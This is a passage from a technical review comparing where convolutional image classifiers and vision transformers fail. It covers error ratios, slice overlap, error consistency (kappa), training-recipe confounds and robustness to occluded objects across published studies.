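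A dependency of this kind gives a developer a place to look for a failure slice, for example among pedestrians away from crosswalks, but the lower score there may still be high enough for a correct answer. The developer still has to measure the error rate on real photographs. Generated pictures can also mislead because they differ from photographs in ways that may affect the classifier, which is one reason Gannamaneni and colleagues prefer existing test images.

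CB-SLICE avoids this problem and gives the clearest evidence of cause, but only for models with a concept layer. SAIA needs only a model's scores, so a researcher could run the same edited pictures through a ResNet and a ViT and see whether removing the snow helps both.

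## How to measure a difference in failures between two models

Suppose a ResNet classifies 76% of all test images correctly, but only 50% of those in which something partly hides the object. A ViT gets 81% right overall and 60% right on the same slice. The ViT is more accurate on the slice, and its accuracy drops less, by 21 points compared with 26. But its error rate rises from 19% to 40%, a factor of 2.11, while the ResNet's rises from 24% to 50%, a factor of 2.08. Partly hidden objects are therefore a slightly bigger problem for the ViT when measured by the relative increase in error.

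Someone who needs a model for pictures with hidden objects can pick the ViT simply because it makes fewer mistakes on them. A researcher who wants to know whether attention helps with hidden objects in particular has to allow for the ViT being better in general. The researcher can compare how many percentage points of accuracy each model loses on these pictures, or the factor by which each model's error rate rises. These two measures can disagree whenever the models differ in overall accuracy.

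Differences in percentage points and ratios can disagree widely in practice. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, both models failed more often on the slices that people found than on ordinary web photographs. The failure rate was 41 points higher for ResNet-50 and 27 points higher for ViT-H/14, but the ratio was larger for ViT-H/14, at 22 times compared with less than four times for ResNet-50.

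### Error ratio

Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-X*, call the factor the error ratio and write it in two equivalent ways:

error ratio = (1 − accuracy on the slice) / (1 − accuracy on all images) = P(slice | error) / P(slice)

The second form compares the slice's share of the model's errors with its share of all images. If a slice makes up 5% of the images and has an error ratio of 2, it contains 10% of the errors. A model whose errors are spread evenly across the images has a ratio of 1 on every slice. If we divide a dataset into slices that don't overlap, the ratios average 1 when weighted by slice size, so they measure how a model's errors are distributed, not how many it makes.

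The ratio also has a ceiling that depends on overall accuracy. A model that is right 76% of the time can't have a ratio above 1/0.24, or 4.2, even if it fails on every image in the slice. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the ceiling is 20. If a model improves mainly on easy images, its overall error rate falls faster than its error rate on hard ones, so its ratios on the hard slices go up. This may partly explain why Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found higher error ratios in larger versions of EfficientNet.

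The simplest way to avoid this problem is to compare models with the same overall accuracy. The model that is more accurate on the slice then also has the smaller drop in accuracy and the lower ratio.

### Sixteen factors on ImageNet

To calculate error ratios on ordinary photographs, someone has to record what is unusual about each one. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues asked trained annotators to do this for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Annotators compared each image with three typical pictures of the same class and ticked which of 16 factors set it apart. The factors include pose, background, lighting, texture, shape, subcategory (a distinct type or breed within the class), other prominent objects, and an object or person blocking the view.

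Annotators ticked pose for 80% of the images and background for 71%, so these labels do little to distinguish one image from another. The researchers therefore kept one main factor per image, the one closest in meaning to the annotator's written explanation.

The study covers 2,200 models, and its broadest comparison includes 209 of them. Among those 209, a model's overall accuracy predicted its accuracy on each factor well. Most of the models did poorly on subcategory, texture, object blocking, multiple objects and shape, and did well on pose, pattern, background, colour and partial views. Models trained on larger datasets were more accurate on every factor, but techniques meant to make models more robust brought no significant improvement. ImageNet's labels are also less reliable on the factors where models do worst, which may explain part of the pattern.

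Youbi Idrissi and colleagues conclude that researchers should focus less on architecture and more on training data. But most of the 209 models are convolutional, with only "a few vision transformers", so the agreement between models mainly shows that convolutional models resemble one another.

A separate, more relevant comparison of ResNet-50 and a ViT found high ratios for both on texture, blocked views, subcategory, darkness and multiple objects. The largest differences were on texture, multiple objects and style, where the ViT had lower ratios. On texture, the ResNet's ratio was 2.48 and the ViT's was 2.1. The gap in error rates is wider. The ViT was right on 84% of all images, so its ratio means it failed on about 34% of those with unusual textures. A ResNet-50 with the usual accuracy of about 76% would fail on about 60%. However, the ViT was also trained on the larger version of ImageNet,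 so its advantage could come from the extra data.

Training can change the ratios even when the architecture stays the same. A standard ResNet-50 had a ratio of 2.03 on multiple objects, while one trained with SimCLR, which learns from images without labels, had 1.22. That difference of 0.81 is larger than the difference between the ResNet and the ViT on texture.

It is also less certain, because some of the factors cover very few images:

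| Main factor | Validation images |
|---|---|
| Pose | 15,031 |
| Shape | 675 |
| Subcategory | 586 |
| Texture | 283 |
| Object blocking | 80 |
| Person blocking | 60 |
| Style | 44 |
| Multiple objects | 41 |

If a model fails on half of 41 images, the standard error of its measured failure rate is about eight percentage points. For a ResNet-50, that corresponds to about 0.3 in the error ratio. Only one annotator labelled each image, which adds some further noise.

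The labels also depend slightly on one of the models under test. Annotators recorded how each image differs from "typical" pictures of its class, which were the ones that ResNet-50, a convolutional model, classified correctly with the most confidence. This is probably a minor problem, because 115 more accurate models classified an average of 99.4% of those typical pictures correctly.

### ConvNeXt and ViT at equal accuracy

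Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, used the same factors on much more closely matched models. They argue that comparisons of ResNet with ViT disadvantage convolution, because ResNet lacks newer training recipes and some newer design elements. They instead compared ConvNeXt-B (89 million parameters) with ViT-B/16 (87 million), which need similar amounts of computation.

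One pair of models was trained on labelled images, first from the larger version of ImageNet and then from the standard one. Both models classify 85.5% of the validation images correctly. The other pair was trained with CLIP on 400 million image–text pairs. Its ConvNeXt classifies 66.3% correctly and its ViT 67.0%.

Within each pair, most of the error ratios were about the same. The two supervised models differed only on style and person blocking. The CLIP-trained ConvNeXt had higher ratios than the CLIP-trained ViT on multiple objects and style, and a lower ratio on dark pictures. All four models had high ratios on small objects, object blocking, person blocking, shape, subcategory and texture, and their highest ratio was on texture.

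The few differences may be due to chance. Annotators marked person blocking in only 105 images, and it is the main factor in 60. If a supervised model fails on 30% of those 105 images, its ratio has a standard error of about 0.3. A few gaps of that size across 16 factors and two pairs of models would be unsurprising even if the models were equally good.

Vishniakov and colleagues also report lower error ratios for the CLIP models than for the supervised ones, especially on shape, subcategory, texture, object blocking and darkness. They credit CLIP's more varied training data, but point out that the ratios are relative to very different overall accuracies. Suppose a supervised ConvNeXt and a CLIP ConvNeXt both fail on half the images in a slice. Dividing by their overall error rates gives a ratio of 0.5/0.145, or 3.4, for the supervised model and 0.5/0.337, or 1.5, for the CLIP model. The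 CLIP model looks more than twice as robust, although both are equally accurate on the slice. The comparisons between ConvNeXt and ViT avoid this problem because the overall accuracies within each pair are nearly equal.

This is the best evidence so far that modern models from the two families share their main weaknesses on ordinary photographs. But Vishniakov and colleagues acknowledge that they used models other groups had trained, so they could not control the number or quality of the images each model was trained on.

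### Overlap between the worst slices

ImageNet-X fixes the slices in advance. If a search produces a separate list of failure slices for each model, we can ask how much the lists have in common. The usual measure is the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of items in both sets by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two slices of 100 images with 50 in common have a Jaccard coefficient of 50/150, or 33%. Gannamaneni and colleagues use it to compare the images in a discovered slice with those in slices calculated from true labels. It can also compare sets of slices instead of sets of images, provided the slices for both models come from the same list.

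HiBug2 makes that possible because its slices come from tags that are the same for every model. Chen and colleagues took the worst 10% of slices for each model and measured the overlap:

| Models | Overlap of worst slices |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CLIP and BLIP, classifying bears | 31% |
| Four sizes of RTMPose, locating joints | 73% |
| Four detectors, finding cars and pedestrians | 86% |

If two models ranked the slices at random, they would share about 10% of their worst slices, or about 5% by the Jaccard formula. So 31% is more than chance, but it seems low compared with the shared weaknesses in ImageNet-X.

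The two results are compatible because they describe failures at different levels of detail. For example, two classifiers could both have trouble with unusual colours but fail on different bear images. ImageNet-X has 16 broad factors spread over 1,000 classes. HiBug2's slices combine three tags within five classes of bear and can contain as few as ten images, so a couple of errors can move a slice into or out of the worst tenth. Even the four sizes of RTMPose, which share a design, overlap by only 73%.

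The 31% shouldn't be read as a difference between architectures, mainly because the models were trained on different data. Unlike the ResNet-18, CLIP and BLIP had no training specific to ImageNet and chose between class names, so they could fail because web captions rarely use a phrase such as "sloth bear" or use it loosely. Both also use vision transformers as image encoders, so the models don't divide evenly into convolutional and transformer families.

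The average overlap among the detectors is 86%, even though ViTDet-L is built on a plain vision transformer and YOLOv8 is convolutional. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task itself, since a small or hidden car is hard for any detector. They attribute the low overlap among the classifiers to differences in data. Neither explanation has been tested directly. One way to test the data explanation would be to train the same ResNet-18 on web images and measure how much its worst slices change.

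### Error consistency

Overlap between slices depends on how the search defines them. Error consistency compares two models image by image, so it needs no slices. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced it to compare neural networks with people, applying a statistic that social scientists had long used to measure agreement between raters.

Simply counting how often two models are both right or both wrong is misleading, because accurate models agree on most images anyway. Two models that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of images, even if they have no errors in common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

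κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),  where  c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here c_obs is the share of images on which the models are both right or both wrong, c_exp is the share we would expect if their errors were unrelated, and p₁ and p₂ are the models' accuracies. A κ of 0 means the models agree as often as chance would predict, 1 means they fail on exactly the same images, and a negative value means they agree less often than chance.

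Take the ResNet and the ViT from the beginning of the section and suppose they give these results on 1,000 images:

| | ViT right | ViT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet right | 700 | 60 |
| ResNet wrong | 110 | 130 |

The two models agree on 830 images, so c_obs is 0.83. Chance agreement is 0.76 × 0.81 + 0.24 × 0.19, or 0.661, so κ is (0.83 − 0.661)/0.339, or 0.50. κ cannot reach 1 when the models differ in accuracy. Even if the ResNet failed on every image that the ViT failed on, plus 50 more, κ would be 0.85.

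A recent medical study shows how much correcting for chance matters. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) trained some ResNet-50 networks to detect tumours in infrared images of prostate tissue, and others on versions of the images with all spatial detail averaged away. The two kinds of network made the same prediction 84% of the time. Their κ, calculated here from the predicted labels, was 0.62, which implies that chance alone would produce 58% agreement. For photographs of stained tissue, κ was 0.26. Oh and colleagues infer that the infrared networks had barely used the shapes in the images.

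For convolutional models and transformers, the most useful figures come from Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They tested models on sketches, outlines, silhouettes, pictures repainted in the style of an artwork, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The table shows the κ of a standard ResNet-50 with four other models:

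| Compared with | Sketches | Repainted | Outlines | Silhouettes | Mixed shape and texture | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, another convolutional model | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| ViT-S, a small vision transformer | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| ResNet-50 trained on repainted images | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| BagNet-9, which sees only tiny patches | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

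In all five columns, VGG-16's errors are more like the ResNet's than the ViT's are. But changing the training images makes a bigger difference than replacing convolution with attention, except on silhouettes, where the errors of the ViT and the retrained ResNet are about equally similar to the standard ResNet's.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a dataset contains shortcuts, and that any model flexible enough to learn them will make similar errors. BagNet-9 fits this explanation because it is too restricted to learn the same rules as a full ResNet. However, the gap between BagNet-9 and the ViT is small on the pictures with mixed cues.

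These images are deliberately strange, so the figures don't show how well the models agree on photographs. The silhouette and outline sets also have only 160 images each, and with so few images two unrelated models can have a κ about 0.15 above or below zero by chance. The ViT's lower κ on outlines is probably a real difference, but the difference between 0.68 and 0.71 on silhouettes is too small to distinguish from chance.

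κ also doesn't show where the models disagree. Two models could agree on nearly everything except one slice and still have a high κ. To test a slice, a developer can count the images in it that only one of the models gets right. Suppose a slice has 60 images, and only the ViT is right on ten of them, while only the ResNet is right on three. The ViT is then almost 12 points more accurate on the slice. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 9% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a difference.

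High consistency also doesn't prove that two models work in the same way. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann compare this to sorting algorithms, which can follow quite different steps and still return the same list.

### Where two representations differ

A newer kind of method compares the models' embeddings instead of their answers. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) describes RDX, which looks for groups of images that one model places close together and the other does not. For instance, it might show that a ResNet groups white teddy bears with polar bears while a ViT keeps them apart.

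RDX starts by embedding the same images with both models. Distances in one embedding space are not comparable with those in another, so it replaces them with ranks. For each image, the nearest neighbour has a distance of 1, the next has 2, and so on. If *i* and *j* are two images with distance A in the first model and B in the second, their difference score is

G = tanh(γ · (A − B) / min(A, B))

The division gives more weight to close neighbours. If *j* is the nearest neighbour of *i* in the first model and the 101st in the second, the fraction is (1 − 101)/1, or −100. If the ranks are 500 and 600, the gap is the same but the fraction is only −0.2. The tanh function keeps the score between −1 and 1, and γ controls how quickly it approaches those limits. RDX then clusters images with strongly negative scores and shows the user a small grid of images from each cluster. Swapping the models gives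 the groups that only the second model forms.

Kondapaneni and colleagues first tested RDX on differences they had created. In one test, they removed the concept "spotted wing" from a bird model that represents each picture using 112 concepts. RDX returned a group in which the reduced model mixed birds with and without spots, whereas a standard method produced similar pictures for both models. RDX also found differences between larger models, including DINO and DINOv2, two generations of self-supervised vision model. DINOv2 separated two visually distinct types of gibbon that DINO mixed together.

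Kondapaneni and colleagues did not compare a convolutional model with a transformer of this kind, although RDX would work on any pair. A bigger limitation is that a difference in embeddings need not cause a difference in accuracy. When they compared two versions of CLIP on photographs of maple trees, only some of the groups matched differences in classification. RDX therefore suggests slices on which two models may differ, but the models' error rates still have to be compared on each slice.

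### Pre-training data, recipe and size

The measures described so far can detect a difference between two models, but they can't show whether convolution or attention caused it. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) criticise earlier studies for comparing models that also differed in size, training data, training time and augmentation (the random changes that developers make to training images). Those studies often compared a ResNet-50 with a ViT-B more than three times its size.

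Bai and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, which is similar in size at about 22 million parameters. They trained both for 100 passes through standard ImageNet and got nearly identical accuracies of 76.8% and 76.9%. They then pasted four textured patches designed to mislead the model onto each test image, covering at most a tenth of it. DeiT-S classified 47.7% of these images correctly, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50.

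The training recipe, rather than attention, produced the whole 28-point gap between these closely matched models. DeiT-S had trained with augmentations that the ResNet had not, including CutMix, which pastes part of one training image onto another. When Bai and colleagues added CutMix to the ResNet's training, its accuracy on the patched images rose to 49.1%. Adding a second augmentation raised it to 52.4%, higher than the transformer's.

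DeiT-S stayed ahead on other test sets, by 9.0 points on ImageNet-A, a set of naturally difficult photographs, and by 9.9 on ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and other damage. Bai and colleagues tested whether the training setup could explain these gaps and found only small effects, so they attribute the gaps to the transformer's architecture. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) supports them with a longer training run. When both models were trained with DeiT's full recipe of 300 passes over the training data, DeiT-S was still much more robust than ResNet-50. Changing the ResNet's type of convolution raised its accuracy on clean images to match DeiT-S but did not remove the gap in robustness.

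Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, object to matching recipes at all. To match the ResNet's training length, Bai and colleagues cut DeiT-S's training from 300 passes to 100 and removed some of its augmentations, which made it weaker than the version people use. There may be no neutral recipe. In a related experiment by Bai and colleagues on adversarial examples, training DeiT-S with the ResNet's recipe lowered its accuracy on clean images by 6.6 points, while the transformer's usual optimizer made the ResNet's training collapse.

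Pinto and colleagues therefore compared each model at its best. They tested two transformers, ViT and Swin, against two convolutional models, ConvNeXt and BiT (a family of improved ResNets). Nearly all their tests used models pre-trained on the larger version of ImageNet, and neither transformers nor convolutional models won consistently.

One of their tests shows how much the answer depends on the choice of convolutional model. It replaces the background of each picture with one from another picture, either of the same class or of a random class. The drop in accuracy from the first version to the second measures how much a model relies on the background. The drop was 7.0 points for a BiT model based on ResNet-50, 4.3 for ViT-B and 3.5 for ConvNeXt-B. Transformers would therefore appear to rely less on backgrounds if a study compared ViT-B only with the BiT model, but more if it compared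 ViT-B only with ConvNeXt-B.

They also built a task in which both families could take the same shortcut. Each training image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and either half was enough to give the right answer. When they randomised the digits in the test images, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. When they randomised the photographs instead, every model except the large ViT (95.7%) was still at least 99.6% accurate. Both convolutional models and transformers had learned the digits and ignored the vehicles, as the account by Geirhos and colleagues would predict.

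Training each model with its own best recipe makes sense for someone deciding which to deploy, but it leaves the cause of any difference unknown. Using the same training recipe for both gives better evidence about the cause, but puts one of the models at a disadvantage. A finding is most convincing if it holds under both setups.

The training recipe can change which slices a model fails on, as well as how often it fails. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 repeatedly, changing only the augmentations. Stronger random colour changes made the network more robust to colour and brightness but more sensitive to pose. Two models with the same architecture can therefore have different failure slices if they were trained with different augmentations.

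Size is also hard to match, because models with the same number of parameters can need different amounts of computation. Pinto and colleagues note that two versions of the large ViT both have about 305 million parameters, but the one with smaller patches needs about 61 billion operations per image and the other about 15 billion. Bigger models also don't improve evenly. In the ImageNet-X study, deeper ResNets had lower error ratios on most factors but considerably higher ones on object blocking. Comparing a small ResNet with a large ViT on blocked objects could therefore confuse the effect of depth with that of attention.

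### Carrying a slice from one model to another

Spotlight, George and PlaneSpot search a classifier's own features, so the slices they return are regions of that classifier's embedding space. Such a region has no counterpart in another model. ResNet-50 represents each image with 2,048 numbers and ViT-B with 768. Even if the counts were equal, the tenth number in one model would not correspond to the tenth in the other.

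A developer can test a second model on the images in a slice, but the comparison is unfair if those images were chosen using the first model's errors. Suppose a ResNet and a ViT are both right on 80% of every kind of image, so neither has any failure slices, and their κ is 0.5. On 1,000 images, both are then right on 720 and both wrong on 120, and each is right alone on 80. A search through the ResNet's errors returns a slice on which, by chance, the ResNet is right only half the time. The ViT fails on 60% of the images that the ResNet gets wrong and 10% of those it gets right, so its expected accuracy on the slice is 65%. The ViT appears to be 15 points better, although the models are equally good. A search through the ViT's errors would favour the ResNet by the same amount.

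This bias remains whichever embedding is used, because Domino would still form the groups using one model's predictions. An outside embedding such as CLIP only solves the problem of incompatible features. A fairer procedure is to search for slices in both models, describe each slice, and test both models on new images that fit the description. Slices made from attribute tags need new images too, since choosing the tag combinations on which one model performs worst also favours the other.

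Several slice discovery papers include both a ResNet and a ViT, but the models differ in accuracy, training data or size. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* comes closest to a direct comparison in its test of Domino's descriptions, but the result depends on how the descriptions are worded. With descriptions from templates, the ViT's failure rate was 7.3 points higher than on ordinary web photographs, and the ResNet's was 4.7 points higher. With descriptions from a captioning model, the ViT's was 6.0 points higher and the ResNet's 9.8.

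The supervised ConvNeXt and ViT that Vishniakov and colleagues matched would be good candidates for a proper test because anyone can download them. At 85.5% accuracy, each makes only about seven errors per class on the ImageNet validation images, so researchers would have to look for failures that span multiple classes or collect many more photographs.

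## Occluded and partly visible objects

An object may be only partly visible in a photograph because something stands in front of it or the edge of the frame cuts it off. Researchers also create an artificial version by blanking out parts of a picture. All three remove information, but they differ in what remains visible and what they add to the image.

A classifier can cope with one way of hiding part of an object and fail on another. If a lorry hides the back half of a bus, the lorry's wheels and windows may count as evidence for another label. If the frame cuts off the back half, the front half stays in one piece and nothing new enters the picture. If a researcher blanks out half the picture in scattered squares, fragments of the whole bus remain, along with dozens of sharp-edged black squares that no camera would record. In ImageNet-X, most models handled partial views much better than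 blocked objects. Most experiments that compare convolutional models with transformers block or delete parts of the image, so they provide little evidence about objects cut off by the frame.

### Deleted patches

The most dramatic result in favour of transformers comes from deleting parts of images. Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, divided each ImageNet validation image into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out some of them. They chose the squares at random or targeted the foreground or the background, which they told apart using the attention of DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels.

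DeiT-S classified 70% of the images correctly when half of the squares were deleted at random, while ResNet-50 classified 0.1% correctly, the rate expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. The larger DeiT-B was still 37% accurate with 90% of the squares deleted. Transformers also remained much more accurate than ResNet-50 when the deletions targeted the foreground or background. DeiT-B's accuracy fell from 81.7% on whole images to about 70% when half of either region was deleted.

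Missing information cannot fully explain ResNet-50's sharp drop in accuracy. In another test, Naseer and colleagues shrank each image to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in the corner of a black 224 by 224 background. The whole object remained in view, yet ResNet-50's accuracy averaged 5.4%, compared with 62.9% for DeiT-S. The smaller size may account for some of the drop, but the large black area also seems to hurt ResNet-50's accuracy.

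A conference abstract, *A deeper look into occlusion types* (King, Aminoff and Leeds, 2026), supports the same conclusion. The researchers covered about a quarter of each of 80 objects with horizontal lines. Standard convolutional models did significantly better when the lines blended in with the object or the background than when they were black. For transformers and newer convolutional models such as ConvNeXt, the colour made little difference.

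Deleting whole squares may also favour a ViT, because it divides an image into square patches. If the deleted squares line up with these patches, half of the tokens are black and the other half enter the model unchanged. Attention can then give the black tokens little weight. A ResNet's filters slide across the boundaries of the deleted squares, so many of its features mix visible and black pixels, and the mixing spreads from layer to layer.

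Naseer and colleagues checked this by shifting the squares out of line with the patches, changing their size and deleting single pixels. The transformers still outperformed ResNet-50, so alignment isn't the whole explanation, but it does matter. ViT-L, the "large" version, lost a lot of accuracy when the squares were shifted, and transformers did best when the size of the deleted squares was a multiple of the model's patch size.

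Training may also explain the difference. DeiT normally trains with CutMix and other heavy augmentation, and in experiments by Bai and colleagues, CutMix alone closed the gap on misleading patches. But Naseer and colleagues trained versions of DeiT without augmentation, on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of artworks. These versions were still more robust to deletion than a ResNet-50 trained on the same kind of pictures.

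Neither result shows that convolution causes the drop in accuracy, because a modern convolutional model loses far less. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues, 2022) repeated the random deletions with ConvNeXt and Swin, which have similar sizes and training recipes. The older convolutional models in the original experiment lost half their accuracy with about 10% of the squares deleted, and all of it by about 40%. ConvNeXt kept much of its accuracy even with half the squares deleted. It trailed Swin slightly up to that point and by much more beyond it. Attention may therefore help when very little of the picture is left, but most of the gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 at 50% deletion must have other causes.

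### Occluders in photographs

Good performance on images occluded by blank squares does not necessarily carry over to ordinary occlusion. *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models* (2019) drew this conclusion from tests of people and older networks, before vision transformers existed. Later tests on photographs support it: the large advantage transformers have on blank squares mostly disappears.

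One such test is occluded-PASCAL3D+, which pastes other objects over photographs from 12 classes. Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *NOVUM*, trained four standard models further on the unoccluded photographs and measured their accuracy at three levels of occlusion:

| Model | No occlusion | 20–40% hidden | 40–60% hidden | 60–80% hidden | Mean of the three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
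| ResNet-50 | 99.3% | 93.8% | 77.8% | 45.2% | 72.3% |
| Swin-T | 99.4% | 93.6% | 77.5% | 46.2% | 72.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.3% | 94.7% | 80.3% | 49.4% | 74.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 99.4% | 95.3% | 81.3% | 50.9% | 75.8% |

The models are almost equally accurate without occlusion, so we can compare the other columns directly. ResNet-50 and Swin-T are nearly tied, and the best of the four is convolutional. The difference between ConvNeXt and Swin-T, which each have about 30 million parameters, is larger than the difference between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16.

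NOVUM, the method Jesslen and colleagues propose, averaged 81.6% with a ResNet-50 as its feature extractor. It represents each class by about 1,100 feature vectors arranged on a three-dimensional box. It matches every position in the image to one of these vectors or to the background, then adds up the matches. The positions covered by an occluder can match the background without ruining the matches elsewhere. A convolutional model can therefore handle occlusion better than any of these transformers if its last stage combines features in this way. However, NOVUM needs training images labelled with each object's pose.

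Pasted objects still differ from real ones, which cast shadows and tend to appear in crowded scenes. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, collected about 88,000 pictures of objects from videos, in 23 classes, with labels for how much of each object was hidden. They trained the models further on unoccluded pictures only. They also pasted boxes and other objects onto unoccluded test pictures, which allows a comparison between real and artificial occlusion:

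| Model | No occlusion | Real, up to 50% | Real, over 50% | Black boxes, up to 50% | Black boxes, over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.3% | 65.1% | 46.8% | 75.5% | 54.0% |
| ViT-B | 80.0% | 65.9% | 47.7% | 36.7% | 25.8% |
| DeiT-B | 86.2% | 72.9% | 57.4% | 86.2% | 74.8% |
| Swin-B | 89.1% | 75.1% | 59.4% | 88.2% | 78.5% |

Swin was the most accurate model both under real occlusion and without occlusion. Kassaw and colleagues conclude that all the models lose accuracy at about the same rate and that none has an advantage specific to occlusion. Which of Swin and ResNet-50 degrades more depends on the measure. From no occlusion to more than 50%, Swin loses 29.7 points of accuracy and ResNet-50 loses 32.5, but Swin's error rate rises by a factor of 3.7 and ResNet-50's by 2.6.

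ResNet-50 and ViT-B avoid this difficulty because they are almost equally accurate on unoccluded pictures. Their accuracies stay within one point of each other at both levels of real occlusion. This is good evidence against a large benefit from attention, at least for these two models.

ViT-B does far worse than ResNet-50 on images with black boxes, the reverse of what Naseer and colleagues found with deleted squares. The smaller boxes barely affect DeiT-B, though. DeiT-B has essentially the same architecture as ViT-B, so the difference must come from training or fine-tuning.

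Kassaw and colleagues nevertheless consider artificial occlusion a reasonable substitute for real occlusion when ranking models. They ranked 14 model versions under real occlusion and five artificial kinds, and the rankings agreed far more than they would by chance. But their statistical test only rules out random rankings. ViT-B ranked eighth under moderate real occlusion and last under all five artificial kinds, so anyone relying on pasted boxes would have badly underrated it.

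Real occlusion also comes with other difficulties, such as blur and small size. Kassaw and colleagues selected 552 test pictures for a comparison with people, leaving out blurred and very small ones. On these, Swin's accuracy was 17 points lower for objects more than 50% occluded than for unoccluded ones, compared with 30 points lower on the full test set. Blur and small size therefore probably cause part of the drop on the full set. As with snow and low sun, occlusion may not cause all the errors in a slice labelled "occluded".

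On the selected pictures, people recognised 80.0% of the objects that were more than half hidden, and the best version of Swin recognised 77.2%. Each occlusion level has only 184 pictures, so the difference is about five pictures.

### Fences, leaves and rubble

The type of occluder can matter as much as the share of the object it covers. Kassaw and colleagues compared how well Swin and people recognized objects partly covered by solid grey boxes, or by grids or slanting lines, which leave gaps like those in a fence. When the occluder covered most of the object, Swin did nearly as well as people on the boxes but much worse than people on the grids and lines.

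Kassaw and colleagues then covered pictures with evenly spaced black squares of different sizes. Squares of up to four pixels a side put Swin at a greater disadvantage than squares of eight pixels or more. Swin's patches are four pixels wide, so a larger square can blacken whole patches and leave others clean. Many tiny squares put some black into nearly every patch, unlike the favourable case in which deleted squares line up with the patches. Each experiment had only five participants, and they did not compare a convolutional model with people in the same way, so the results don't show whether ResNet or ConvNeXt shares Swin's weakness.

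Objects behind dense leaves are even harder to recognise. *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video* (Pflugfelder, Lindenbaum and Cremers, 2026) tested a ViT version of CLIP on videos of a grey cartoon ape moving behind randomly placed triangles, with 24 labels to choose from. With about 90% of the ape hidden, CLIP was right 2% of the time, no better than guessing. Different parts of the ape showed through in different frames, and when the frames of each video were aligned on the ape and averaged, CLIP's accuracy was 70%. The test used only one object, but it shows that a model can fail on every frame of a video that contains enough information to recognise the object.

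An occluder's texture adds to the difficulty. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) trained the vision transformer DINOv2 to distinguish 196 types of car, then covered test pictures with irregular patches of plain grey, smoke, vegetation or rubble. Vegetation and rubble reduced accuracy more than smoke or plain grey. Attention maps suggest this is because the model often attended to the vegetation and rubble, whereas with grey patches it still concentrated on the visible parts of the car.

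OASIC, a proposed remedy for occlusion, compares each picture with unoccluded reference pictures and marks the pixels that look out of place. It paints those pixels grey, estimates how much of the picture is covered, and then chooses from a set of classifiers, each trained with a different maximum amount of grey masking.

Gijzen and colleagues summarise accuracy across all levels of occlusion as the area under a curve. On this measure, OASIC scored 23.7 points higher than the same model trained on clean pictures, and 18.5 points higher than one trained on pictures with vegetation pasted in. Occlusion is therefore still a serious weakness of a strong pre-trained encoder in 2026, and training on occluded pictures does not fully fix it. Gijzen and colleagues tested no convolutional model, so the study doesn't show whether DINOv2's pre-training or its architecture makes it sensitive to texture.

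These results also suggest that a developer who searches for slices by attribute should record the type of occluder as well as how much of the object it covers. A tag such as "partly hidden" would group cars behind a wall with cars behind a hedge, and the average could hide a model's failures on cars behind hedges.

### Simulated scenes that change one thing at a time

In photographs, occlusion tends to vary with distance, lighting and clutter. Ruiz and colleagues avoided this by building scenes in a simulator. They placed 92 models of household objects in a virtual kitchen under 27 kinds of lighting and produced 272,000 pictures. For each combination of object and lighting, they changed one property and kept the rest of the scene the same.

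Both families do worse on simulated pictures than on photographs, but not equally. ConvNeXt was more accurate than the Swin model of the same size in all five pairs tested. In the largest pair, ConvNeXt scored 43.1% and Swin 36.3% across all the simulated pictures, although the two were almost equal on ImageNet. Simply comparing accuracy on occluded scenes would therefore mix sensitivity to occlusion with sensitivity to simulation.

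Ruiz and colleagues instead start from an easy version of each scene, such as one without an occluder. They count only the scenes that a model gets right in that version:

conserved share = scenes right before and after the change / scenes right before the change

An answer counts as right if the correct label is among the model's top five. Suppose ConvNeXt is right on 80 of 100 easy scenes and stays right on 60 of those after an occluder appears, so its conserved share is 75%. If Swin is right on 70 and stays right on 56, its share is 80%. Swin is then more robust by this measure, even though it stays right on fewer scenes. The measure may favour Swin slightly, because the extra scenes that only ConvNeXt gets right before occlusion are probably borderline and easy to lose.

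To test occlusion, Ruiz and colleagues moved a stone bookend, a red die or a green L-shaped block across the view from left to right. ConvNeXt and Swin were affected similarly, and both lost many correct answers when the occluder was directly in front of the object. At that point, every Swin model kept more of its correct answers than its ConvNeXt counterpart. With less occlusion, Swin often did slightly better.

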